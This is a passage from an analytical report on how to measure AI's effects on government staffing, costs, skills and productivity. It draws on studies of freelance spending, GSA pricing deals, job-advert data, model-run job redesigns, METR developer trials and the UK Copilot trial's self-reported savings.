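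A larger problem is that the ratio compares two changes in spending without showing who, if anyone, took over the work. A firm that stops paying a freelance designer may give the job to an employee, use a design agency that is not on the list of marketplaces, or do without new designs. None of this would show up as AI spending, so the ratio would make the AI look very cheap. Stevens also left out AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta because he could not isolate it in the records, and he could not see what firms spent on servers or engineers to run AI themselves.

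The choice of firms probably also exaggerates the fall in freelance spending. A firm that hired freelancers for a one-off website in spring 2022 would count as highly exposed, and its spending on them would drop afterwards even without AI. Stevens reports that the most exposed firms already had significantly higher marketplace spending in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and he calls this a potential problem. He argues that the later drop is much larger and lasts longer, and it does coincide with growing AI spending, but a general decline in these firms' need for freelancers could produce part of the pattern.

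In a later study of employees, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment data to employment histories from online professional profiles for 21,559 US firms. Over the two years after firms started paying for AI, the third of adopters that spent the most on it per employee had about 10% more staff than similar firms that had not yet started. Adopters that spent less showed no clear change. Adopters were already larger and growing faster before they started, and comparing them with later adopters reduces this bias but may not remove it. The two studies use different samples, so they cannot show that employees took over the freelancers' work, but they do show why a fall in payments to outsiders is weak evidence of a fall in total labour.

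The ratio from these firms is hard to apply to government. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* attributes the early cuts to the ease of dropping freelancers, who get no severance pay and do well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the organisation. A government IT contractor may work for years in a team with security clearance, under a contract that the agency can end only at some cost. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that findings from freelance platforms are hard to generalise even within the private sector, because the platforms mostly offer short contracts for individuals.

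The figure already appears in the debate about government. In Federal News Network's *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work*, Gleb Tsipursky, who runs an AI consultancy, describes a "25-to-1 cost gap" and urges managers to look for it in routine drafting, summarising and coding. He warns against treating it as simple substitution, and expects agencies to notice AI's effects first in shorter clearance times, fewer contractor hours on routine work and vacancies left open longer. These are sensible things to measure, but agencies should not use the 25-to-1 figure in a business case.

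### When the contractor uses the AI

Suppliers use AI too. If AI cuts the time a firm needs to document an old computer system from 1,000 hours to 700, at £100 an hour, the type of contract determines who benefits from the £30,000 saving.

| Contract | Agency pays | Saving kept by the firm | Hours the agency sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | £70,000 | None | 700 |
| Fixed price | £100,000 | £30,000 | None |
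| Incentive contract, saving split evenly | £85,000 | £15,000 | 700, if the firm reports its costs |

A firm that bills by the hour loses £30,000 of income if it uses AI and reports its hours honestly, so it has a reason to avoid AI or to be vague about the time. A firm on a fixed price keeps the gain, so it has a strong reason to use AI but no reason to tell the agency. The agency may recover the gain when it next tenders the work, if rival firms have also become faster and bid lower.

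This also undermines the conversion rate in the ledger. If all the contractors in the invented agency work for fixed prices, and by the second year AI lets them do the same work in 15% fewer hours, the £12.2 million buys about 94 person-years instead of 111. The total fall in human labour is then about 57 person-years instead of 40, but the agency's accounts would look the same in both cases.

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause that would have made contractors' use of AI slightly easier to measure. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), contractors would have had to identify the AI systems they used in performing the work. GSA's purpose was to protect government data, so agencies would still not have known how many hours those systems saved.

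The final version dropped most of this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. It exempts a contractor's internal tools if the government neither receives nor uses them, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The law firm Wiley adds in an alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), that the clause automatically drops out of a contract when a supplier uses language models only in its own systems. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of a formal rule-making process with another round of public comment.

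An agency can ask in the contract for total hours by type of task every quarter, including on fixed-price work. Suppliers who have agreed a price for a report can reasonably object to disclosing what software they use, but an evaluator needs much less information than that. Federal rules leave a similar gap on the buyer's side. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

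A full count also includes the time officials spend checking suppliers' work. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 that the Australian employment department had paid for a report with invented references. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used generative AI. The refund would reduce the department's recorded spending on consultants, although nobody had saved any useful work. Contract databases also omit the time officials spend tracing false references in a supplier's report.

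### Prices that will not last

The ledger's £1.1 million for AI assumes an ordinary price, but US federal agencies have often paid less. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices with software companies for all agencies. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and later that month it announced Google's Gemini tools for $0.47.

Those prices are now ending at different times for different products:

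- ChatGPT moved to pricing by use from 1 October 2026, at a discount of 50% for 27 months, according to GSA.
- Claude followed later that month, at 40% off, as reported by Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
- Gemini stays at $0.47 until 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.
- USAi, the government's own shared AI platform, was free but now charges agencies, according to Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

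Such changes can turn a saving into a loss even when the work stays the same. The table applies them to the invented agency, which spent £60 million before it had AI. It assumes that the agency's AI use would cost £1.1 million at list price.

| Price of the AI | AI cost | Total cost | Compared with £60m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Almost nothing | £59.20m | £0.80m less |
| 50% off | £0.55m | £59.75m | £0.25m less |
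| 40% off | £0.66m | £59.86m | £0.14m less |
| List price | £1.10m | £60.30m | £0.30m more |

An evaluation in the promotional year would report a saving of 1.3%, but the same agency would lose money at list price with no change in use. Usage-based pricing adds another risk, because the bill grows as staff find more uses for the tool. At 50% off, the saving would disappear if use rose by 45%. Wilkinson quotes a Forrester analyst's warning that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost, and GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption.

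GSA credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 in savings per employee. These savings are on the price of software, and their size depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought. For example, an agency that would never have bought 10,000 licences at full price has not saved the difference between that price and the discounted one.

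Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that low introductory prices can leave agencies with less bargaining power at renewal, because it is hard to switch tools once staff have built their routines around one. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her advice to secure terms and "build the capacity to walk away" before the promotion ends. GSA presents the discounted deals as a way to try the technology before a long-term purchase, which is a fair reason to accept them.

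A staffing study should calculate costs twice, once with the price the agency paid for AI and once with the price it expects to pay after renewal. The number of people can also change with the price. An agency that let a translation contract lapse when its AI cost a dollar may go back to the translators when it has to pay full price, so an evaluator should check the contractor figures again a year after the price rises.

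## Tracking changes in skills and grades

A count of staff and supplier hours can stay level while the work changes, because it treats every hour as the same. In the hypothetical benefits office, AI cuts the time a claim takes from 150 minutes to 120. If managers keep all 1,000 caseworkers and let them decide more claims, headcount, job titles, grades and the pay bill stay the same, but the caseworkers spend their day differently.

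| Task | Share of working time before AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read the case file | 33% | 17% |
| Speak to the claimant | 20% | 25% |
| Decide the claim | 27% | 29% |
| Write the decision letter | 20% | 4% |
| Check the AI's summary and letter | 0% | 25% |

Reading and writing used to take more than half of the day and now take about a fifth. Checking is a new task and takes a quarter of the day. An office that used to recruit people who wrote clear letters may now need people who notice when a summary leaves out a medical report.

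### Four ways to see the change

Grade mix, the share of posts at each grade, is the easiest record to obtain because any payroll contains it. The mix can shift even when no office changes how it works. Suppose an agency has a headquarters of 500 people, 20% of them junior, and a contact centre of 500, 60% of them junior. Overall, 40% of its staff are junior. If a budget cut removes 200 contact-centre posts in proportion across grades, the agency's junior share falls to 35%, although neither office's mix has changed. An evaluator should therefore measure the change inside each office and average the results using the offices' original sizes. Regrading can also distort the measure. A manager who cannot raise a specialist's pay may move the post up a grade, which makes the agency look more expert although the same people are doing the same work.

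Occupation mix is based on the job codes in personnel records. It distinguishes clerks from accountants on the same pay, but comparisons over time depend on the codes keeping the same meaning.

Job adverts add detail about skills, though only for the jobs an agency is filling.

A repeated task survey is the only one of the four records that would have caught the change in the table. The agency asks staff in the same jobs, at the same time of year, how they divide their time among a fixed list of tasks. The list needs a line for checking AI output from the first round, even if everyone answers zero, or people will later record that time as ordinary casework. The agency would need 144 people in each round to detect a rise of five percentage points in the share of time spent on checking, by the rule of thumb used for trials, if that share varies between people with a standard deviation of 15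 points. The time diaries that the ONS piloted with public-sector workers in February 2024 could serve as a baseline if somebody repeated them.

### Routine and expert posts in US agencies

The most detailed study of staff mix in government uses occupation codes. Pieroni and Rossello Roig averaged their fixed exposure scores over each agency's staff, using 23 quarters of US federal employment records from early 2019 to late 2024. They count administrative, clerical and blue-collar posts as routine, and professional and technical posts as expert.

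For every agency and quarter, the regression relates the change in the routine share to the change in exposure:

change in routine share = β × change in exposure + effects of changes in average pay and headcount + an effect for the quarter

It then does the same for the expert share and for the ratio of median to mean pay, which rises when salaries bunch together.

| Outcome | β, basic version | β, also holding constant changes in age, education, tenure and type of appointment |
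|---|---|---|
| Routine share of posts | −0.301 | −0.198 |
| Expert share of posts | +0.282 | +0.208 |
| Median pay ÷ mean pay | +0.193 | +0.151 |

All six estimates are statistically significant. In the more cautious ones, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure over a quarter (0.0718) went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the routine share and a rise of 1.5 points in the expert share.

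These numbers look like AI pushing out routine work, but with fixed scores an agency's exposure moves only with its staff mix:

change in exposure = sum over occupations of (fixed score × change in that occupation's share of staff)

An agency with 400 warehouse workers, each with an exposure score of 0.2, and 600 accountants, each with a score of 0.8, would have an average exposure of 0.56. If it closed a depot and replaced 100 warehouse workers with accountants, its exposure would rise to 0.62, its routine share would fall from 40% to 30%, and its expert share would rise from 60% to 70%. The regression relates one change in staff mix to another, which is why Pieroni and Rossello Roig state that it "does not, and cannot" identify the effects of deploying AI.

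The measure could also miss a real effect. Suppose the agency employed 400 clerks instead of warehouse workers, and that clerks and accountants both scored 0.8. If AI took over filing and the agency replaced 100 clerks with accountants, the routine share would fall by ten points, but exposure would not change.

The result for expert posts depends on how the researchers define an expert. It became stronger when they counted only professionals with at least ten years' service, but turned negative when they counted the best-paid quarter of staff. They attribute the reversal to managers, who are also highly paid but whose work AI helps less. That may be so, but the growth in expertise is not settled, because a reasonable alternative measure shows a decline.

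They also found that the outcomes were not already trending before exposure changed. This is less reassuring than it would be in a study of AI use, because any reorganisation changes both exposure and outcomes in the same quarter. Some changes in exposure may not reflect changes in work. The Army's exposure jumped in 2020 and the Defense Department's reversed around 2021, probably because of reorganisations or new job classifications.

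The routine share of posts can also fall when no routine posts are lost. If an agency with 500 routine and 500 expert posts hires 100 more experts, its routine share falls from 50% to 45%. The model in the same paper predicts this kind of growth where job protection stops an agency from cutting routine staff. Evaluators should report the number of posts alongside shares, and would need logs of AI use by occupation to link changes in either to AI.

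### AI skills in job adverts

Job adverts can show a change in required skills before job codes do. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) analyses adverts collected by the data company Lightcast in countries on six continents. In government and the public sector, employers sought AI skills in 1.6% of adverts in 2024 and 2.7% in 2025. About 94% of these adverts were for people who use AI, and 6% were for people who build it.

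Government recruitment was shrinking at the same time. Total adverts fell by 17.7% in 2024 and 7.5% in 2025, while AI adverts fell by 16.8% and then grew by 55.7%. For every 1,000 government adverts in 2023, there were about 761 in 2025. Within those totals, AI adverts rose from about 16 to 21, while other adverts fell from about 984 to 740. The increase of five AI adverts is far too small to account for the loss of 244 others, and PwC warns that the figures are not evidence that AI roles replaced other roles or drew on their funding.

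The consultancy also adds up how much the mix of skills in each occupation changed between 2019 and 2025. Government scores 3.0, compared with 1.5 for health and 5.5 for technology and media. The index starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so it includes the effects of the pandemic and everything else that changed office work.

New wording in a job advert may reflect hiring policy more than a change in the job. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, is building AI and data management into core job expectations for its whole workforce, according to *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026). Its adverts should soon mention AI more often, whether or not staff use it much.

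Ledingham and colleagues, who scored the tasks in UK Civil Service adverts, add that managers reuse old descriptions and sometimes have AI write new ones. They found little sign that drafting habits had changed, because the average advert listed 9.7 tasks in 2019 and 10.2 in 2026, but the wording could have changed even though the number of tasks was steady. The count also depends on who or what does the coding. In a check on 200 adverts, the AI model found an average of 12 tasks in each and a human reviewer found 8. If an agency switched from human to automatic coding halfway through a series, its jobs would appear to have become broader.

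### Scoring skills instead of tasks

A score based on a job's tasks can go out of date even if the technology doesn't change, because managers move tasks between jobs when they reorganise. *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity* (Resh, Ming and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the knowledge, skills and abilities that federal jobs require, on the grounds that these change more slowly than tasks.

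The current version of the study covers 435 federal occupations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read official job documents and picked out three kinds of knowledge, three skills and three abilities for each occupation. It then scored each of the nine from 1 to 5 on three separate questions about the next five years, using a collection of research on AI and work:

- Complementarity (average 3.56): how far will AI help people use this competency as they do now?
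- Augmentation (3.31): how far will people have to change the way they use it? This is a narrower meaning than the usual one.
- Substitution (2.38): how far will AI replace the human contribution?

One paragraph of the results gives higher substitution scores, from 2.40 to 2.87, which do not match the paper's own tables.

The method separates parts of a job that an average would combine. For federal economists, data analysis scored 4 for substitution, while knowledge of economic principles scored 2. Examiners of payment vouchers scored high on both augmentation and substitution, which suggests that AI will do much of the routine comparison while examiners investigate discrepancies. A task score would show an agency that AI can match invoices to orders, and the competency scores also show that the remaining examiners will need training in judging what the software flags.

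The scores can also guide a training budget. In an interview with the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025), Resh described matching the scores to staff records at the US Department of Agriculture to see where the most affected people work. Adding employees' ages shows whether those people are close to retirement or have time to retrain. Resh recommends tying training to promotion, and says the findings reflect one point in time and the team should rerun the analysis as models change.

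Resh and colleagues conclude that AI will reconfigure federal work more than replace it, but their scores do not support that conclusion about staffing. The instructions defined substitution as AI that can "fully replicate or replace" what people do, which is a demanding test. Help that makes people faster at their existing work counts as complementarity, even though it can reduce the number of jobs. In the benefits office, AI replaces none of the caseworkers' competencies in full, yet each claim takes a fifth less time and the office could manage with 200 fewer people. The averages are also not directly comparable, because a 4 for "high complementarity" and a 4 for substitution measure different things.

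The scores are a model's judgements, and nobody has checked them against federal employees' actual work. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, ranked the occupations in much the same order, but two models from one company may make the same errors. Each occupation also has one set of scores for all its grades and agencies, although the Civil Service study found wide differences between jobs with the same title.

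### A model redesigns 10,000 jobs

A manager can't tell from either kind of score what the job would look like afterwards. Ledingham and colleagues explored this by having a language model redesign 10,000 Civil Service roles with high average exposure and varied tasks. The model removed tasks it classified as doable by AI, replaced each with a new one, and proposed further work to fill any time this freed.

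The model changed at least one task in 96% of the roles but removed only 12% of the original tasks. Of the replacement tasks, 66% explicitly involved reviewing, validating or checking what AI had produced. Administration fell from 30.0% of working time to 24.6%, and assurance, the category for checking and quality control, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. In a 37-hour week, that is about two hours less administration and two hours more assurance.

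The size of this swap partly reflects the method. Nobody timed the new tasks, and the researchers inferred hours from each task's position in the list. A checking task listed in the same position as the task it replaced would therefore have been given the same hours, though in practice it might take a tenth of the time or, with a bad tool, longer than the original task.

The model freed an average of 2.7 hours a week in about half the roles where it replaced a task. It filled these hours mainly with trackers, regular summaries and sample checks. These extra tasks scored 0.55 for exposure to AI, compared with 0.41 for the tasks people had kept. When the instructions required work that AI could not already do well, the extra tasks scored 0.47, and the share involving direct contact, such as coaching or helping court users, rose from about 23% to 44%. An agency that wants AI to give staff more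 time with the public should probably say so in its redesign brief.

A second exercise redesigned 80 teams with 1,256 posts in total. The researchers decided in advance to remove one post from each team, so the 6.4% fall in posts is an assumption, not a finding. The model chose which role lost the post and regrouped the remaining work.

| Grades | Posts before | Posts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
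| Junior (Administrative and Executive Officers) | 264 | 228 | −13.6% |
| Middle (Higher and Senior Executive Officers) | 718 | 670 | −6.7% |
| Senior (Grades 7 and 6) | 274 | 278 | +1.5% |
| Total | 1,256 | 1,176 | −6.4% |

The model never cut a senior post, although 54 of the teams had one. The number of senior posts rose slightly because the model upgraded a few others. It usually chose a role to cut because the postholder had little authority to make decisions or did work that overlapped with colleagues'. Average exposure varies little between grades, so differences in exposure alone would not produce such a steep pattern. The model's choices seem to reflect an assumption about who is accountable.

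The number of distinct roles fell by 17.7%, from 603 to 496, because the model merged at least two roles in each of 66 teams. Total headcount would not show most of this change and would overstate the saving in pay. If junior, middle and senior posts cost £30,000, £42,000 and £65,000 (invented figures), removing 6.4% of the posts in this way would cut the pay bill by 5.1%.

These are a language model's proposals, and no department has carried them out. Each comes from a single run, and no manager or postholder has reviewed them. The team exercise assumes that handing work between colleagues doesn't slow it down, and it ignores the extra coordination that merged jobs require. Some of the overlap between roles may come from copied advert templates. The exercise can show an agency what it might get if it asked a chatbot for a restructuring plan without saying which skills it wanted to keep.

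### Junior posts and lost expertise

Junior posts in the US federal government shrank in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with AI. The share of federal staff under 30 fell from 8.9% in September 2024 to 7.9% in January 2026, according to an analysis by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service cited in Government Executive's *OPM wants to woo young workers* (2026). The Partnership attributes the fall to the mass dismissal of probationary employees, most of whom had been hired or promoted within the past year. Fortune (2026) counts 386,826 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, of which only about 17,000 were formal reductions in force.

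The result resembles the simulation's, but managers dismissed these people because they had few job protections.

Other decisions affected the supply of young recruits. The government ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought graduate students into federal service for nearly 50 years. A new programme, Tech Force, aimed to hire 1,000 early-career software and data engineers and had hired 325 by August 2026. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, describes early-career talent as a critical skills gap. OPM's *Come for the tool, stay for the network* reports that people under 30 make up roughly 7% of federal staff, compared with about 22% of workers outside government.

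The trend may now reverse, again for reasons unrelated to AI. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of OPM, sets a target that at least 33% of external hires in the 2027 fiscal year should be early-career. If agencies meet it, their junior share will probably rise while AI use is also growing, and a careless study could conclude that AI creates entry-level jobs. The memo also tells agencies to identify where new technology changes the number and type of posts they need, plan for retraining, and report progress every quarter. Those reports could become a valuable record if agencies explain each change separately and name the tool and tasks involved. Attributing a fall in the number of clerks only to "technology" would add nothing to the payroll data.

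Records of new hires show changes sooner than the age profile of the whole workforce, because one year's recruits are a small part of the total. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Talent Acquisition* page gives a simple example: 24.9% of the 5,534 people Washington State hired into permanent jobs in the 2026 fiscal year were under 30. These hires include people returning to state employment, so a series of this kind should count beginners separately.

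Hiring fewer beginners can cause a shortage of senior staff years later. Suppose the benefits office has 100 senior caseworkers who check difficult claims. Ten leave each year, and the office replaces them with caseworkers who have five years' experience. It recruits 40 beginners a year and half of them stay for five years, so it has 20 candidates for the ten places. If AI leads the office to recruit only ten beginners a year, it will eventually have five candidates. The shortage would begin in about the sixth year, long after a typical evaluation had ended with a recorded saving.

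Experience matters more when the remaining work consists of checking. Ledingham and colleagues warn that cutting junior posts may erode the experience that people need to oversee AI, and that knowledge often belongs to a particular person or team. Resh makes a related point about tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by working somewhere for years. In the IBM Center for The Business of Government interview, he gives the example of colleagues who mention a past "incident" by name and all understand what went wrong. A manual would not contain that knowledge, so a language model given only the manual would lack it.

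Courses cannot fully replace this experience, and agencies may struggle even to provide them. Resh describes federal training budgets as fragmented, knowledge of AI as uneven and staff as tired of repeated reforms. The number of people who complete an AI course is easy to report but does not show whether they can spot a mistake.

An agency can test directly whether it is losing expertise. Once a year it could give its checkers 200 AI-drafted decisions containing 20 errors planted by experienced staff, without saying how many there are. If the checkers found 18 errors on average in the first year and 13 in the third, the agency would have evidence of a decline, even if its hours per claim had kept falling. The planted errors must be equally hard to spot each year, and new staff should take the test alongside experienced staff, so that the agency can tell whether individuals are losing skill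 or its most skilled people have left.

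## Judging an agency's assessment of its own AI

Most published figures on the time AI saves in government come from agencies that probably chose and paid for the AI, and may have promised savings from it in a budget bid. If one of these agencies planted errors in its caseworkers' files and found that they caught fewer each year, it would have to decide whether to publish the result.

An agency's assessment of its own AI can go wrong in three ways. Users may misjudge how much faster they work, evaluators may choose a design that cannot isolate the tool's effect, and officials or the supplier may publicise the most flattering number. An independent evaluator who surveyed the same users with the same questions would get the same misjudgements, so readers need to know how a saving was measured as well as who measured it.

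### Users who misjudge their own speed

The clearest evidence of misjudgement comes from programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers chose 246 real jobs, of about two hours each, on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided, job by job, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. The researchers then compared the times:

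change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

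The developers also timed themselves in this trial, but they recorded how long each job had taken. Because the coin toss provided the comparison, nobody had to estimate how long the same job would have taken with or without AI. An agency could do this without monitoring software if its caseworkers logged the minutes they spent on each claim and a lottery decided which claims they handled with AI.

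Sixteen programmers working on software they knew well are a poor model for a benefits office, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI may be useful in many other settings. Subtracting 39 percentage points from a civil servant's estimate would therefore not correct it. But the trial shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong after months of doing the work.

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. They thought a task would take 43.3 seconds with AI, and it took 86.2. By subtraction, they expected to need about 99 seconds without AI and needed about 94, so nearly all of the error came from underestimating how long the task would take with AI. Trying the tool did not correct this, as participants who had already done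 a task with AI were less likely than others to think they would be faster on their own.

If office workers are also worse at estimating how long a task takes with AI than without it, a diary measures time savings better than a survey. Someone who notes that a briefing took 90 minutes with Copilot has to estimate only how long it would have taken without it. A survey that asks for "time saved per day" makes workers estimate both. The evidence for this error comes from tasks of a minute or two, though, and people may remember a day's work less well.

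### What newer tools changed

The AI in the 2025 trial is long out of date, and METR's later work suggests real gains, though METR has struggled to measure them. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reported that jobs took 18% less time with AI among developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

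METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld jobs they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from taking part.

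Government trials are likely to run into the same problem as staff get used to the tools. Suppose AI saves a caseworker an hour on each of the two hardest claims out of ten and ten minutes on each of the others, for an average of 20 minutes. If the caseworker keeps those two out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial will show a saving of only ten minutes. An agency can prevent this by drawing the claims from the queue itself instead of letting caseworkers choose them.

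Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown much larger. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI made people three times as fast. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR expected such a gap because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as an elaborate dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

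Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random. For an agency, the lesson is that a survey question's wording matters, since the same people in the same week can give a much larger number when asked about speed than when asked about value.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the point that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An agency whose staff all have an assistant already could test a replacement this way. The test would measure the time saved by the upgrade, but not the time the first assistant had saved compared with no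 AI.

### Expectations before and after a pilot

Opinions of a tool also change with use, so an agency that surveys staff only at the end will miss the change. The North Carolina Department of Transportation surveyed 175 employees before an eight-week Copilot pilot in 2025 and again in the last week. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, analysed the 124 who gave usable answers both times. On a five-point scale, the average rating of Copilot's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62. Ratings of trust, ease of use and intention to keep using it hardly changed.

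The researchers also sorted people by their first answers into 35 "Skeptics", 70 "Cautiously Positive" users and 19 "Champions". Eight weeks later, 68% of the Champions had moved to a less enthusiastic group and 40% of the Skeptics had become cautiously positive. Some of this movement would have happened without Copilot, because people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the second time. That cannot explain the fall in the average across all 124 people, though the change in wording from what Copilot "will" do to what it had done might explain a little of it.

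People therefore wanted to keep a tool that had turned out less useful than they had hoped. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions could not have detected such a disappointment because it had no survey from before its trial. North Carolina's usefulness ratings measure opinion, not working time, so they could have fallen even if the tool saved time.

### How 26 minutes reached the public

The UK's cross-government Copilot trial shows how an analysts' caveat can be left out when findings are announced to the public. On 2 June 2025 the government published a ministerial statement, a press release and the Government Digital Service report behind them. The table compares the public claims with the corresponding parts of the report.

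| Public claim | In the report |
|---|---|
| Ministerial statement: the tool has "a strong impact on time savings", averaging 26 minutes a day | Users estimated the minutes themselves, and readers should consider the figure alongside other research |
| Press release: an average "across the full cohort of 20,000" | 7,115 users answered the survey |
| Microsoft UK's chief executive, in the press release: "more time delivering what matters" | The trial could not identify how people spent the time saved |
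| Press release: "nearly 2 working weeks" a year | 13 working days, which is 2.6 working weeks |

*AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025), a written statement to MPs, leaves out the number of replies and the fact that users estimated their own savings. It does include the 17% of users who noticed no clear saving. The UK government's press release disclosed that the figures were self-reported only in the notes to editors at the end, after the headline claim about 1,130 people's working time.

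In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the press office made the saving look smaller than the report did. Carelessness explains that better than spin. The same press release said AI could help with "half of office work", citing research by the Alan Turing Institute, but the institute's figure for the public sector is 41%. Its closest figure is 47%, for staff outside the front line.

The report itself is partly responsible. Its results chapter explains that the savings were self-reported, but its executive summary says that participants "saved an average of 26 minutes a day", with no qualification. The report also lists several limitations that could have held back use of Copilot: Christmas shortened the last month, some licences arrived late, busy staff had little time to learn, and the software kept changing. These suggest that the true saving might be larger. The list omits weaknesses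 that could have inflated the figure, such as who chose to answer the survey and the lack of a comparison group. The report concludes that the factors it lists "have not changed the overall outcome".

Microsoft, the supplier, then had a government endorsement to advertise. It republished the press release, including the notes, almost word for word on its own site as *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*. A feature in its WorkLab newsletter described the trial as a rare look at AI in a large public organisation. The feature mentioned near the start that the results reflected self-reported experiences, which gave that caveat more prominence than the government had.

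### The Veterans Affairs figures

FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies*, a trade magazine article, reports two results from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays disability benefits to former soldiers. More than 95,000 people use the department's internal chatbot, VA GPT, and report saving two to three hours a week. A separate system, Automated Decision Support, helped cut the average time for processing a claim from 141 days to 81.

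The first figure has the same weakness as the British one. Two to three hours a week is 24 to 36 minutes a day, a range that includes the UK's 26. Across 95,000 users, that is 190,000 to 285,000 hours a week, or the work of about 4,750 to 7,100 full-time employees. FedTech gives neither a response rate nor a comparison group.

The fall in processing time looks more solid, because it comes from dates in a claims system and not from opinions. But days are a measure of waiting, and a claim spends most of its 141 days in a queue. For an office that decides about as many claims as it receives:

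average wait in days ≈ claims waiting ÷ claims decided per day

Suppose the invented benefits office decides 2,000 claims a day and has 282,000 waiting, so the average wait is 141 days. To cut the wait to 81 days, the office has to reduce the queue to 162,000. Deciding those 120,000 extra claims is a one-time job that takes 300,000 hours, at 2.5 hours each. Its 1,000 caseworkers could do it with about six hours of overtime a week for a year. They could then go back to normal hours and the wait would stay at 81 days, although each claim would take as much staff time as before.

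The real department may have saved a great deal of labour as well. Its backlog, as it defines the term, fell below 100,000 claims for the first time since 2020, and software that gathers evidence could plausibly have contributed. To find out how much, an evaluator would need the number of new claims and the staff hours per claim before and after, including overtime and suppliers' hours.

The evaluator would also need a record of mistakes. The department reported that 94% of its decisions on individual issues were accurate, but only 83% of whole claims. The figures are compatible because a claim often covers several medical conditions, and one mistake makes the whole claim inaccurate. If every claim had three issues and errors occurred at random, 94% accuracy on each would leave 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 83%, of claims free of error. The department's press office would naturally prefer to publicise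 the higher figure, but veterans care whether the whole claim is right. At a congressional hearing in April, Ryan Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, a veterans' association, testified that "quality must be treated more substantially than speed".

Neither accuracy figure shows whether faster processing caused more mistakes, since that requires the same measure from the time when claims took 141 days. If it did, somebody would have to do part of the work again. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, separates time that a tool saves from time that it moves, for example from the person who writes a document to whoever later finds the mistake in it. To weigh the two, Lijo proposes a break-even cost:

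break-even cost of an error = time saved ÷ extra errors that reach the public

If AI saves the benefits office 500 hours on 1,000 claims but lets through 20 more wrong decisions, it saves 25 hours for each extra error. If the phone calls, appeals and corrections for an average error take more than 25 hours, the tool creates more work than it saves. Agencies rarely see this in a pilot, because appeals arrive months later and often go to a different office.

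### Why agencies should still evaluate themselves

Even so, excluding agencies would make the measurement worse. They hold the case records, payrolls and software logs, and they know when a form changed or a team lost its manager. An outside researcher would need months to get access to the data and would still have to ask agency staff what the codes meant.

Two UK departments have also shown that civil servants will publish unfavourable results about AI tools their departments have bought. The Department for Business and Trade said in its executive summary that it had found no evidence of higher productivity from Copilot, even though the evaluators worked in the directorate responsible for the department's technology. While 72% of diary-keepers were satisfied with the tool and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, the evaluators also reported that people took longer to schedule meetings with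 it. They disclosed that they had used Copilot to transcribe their interviews about it.

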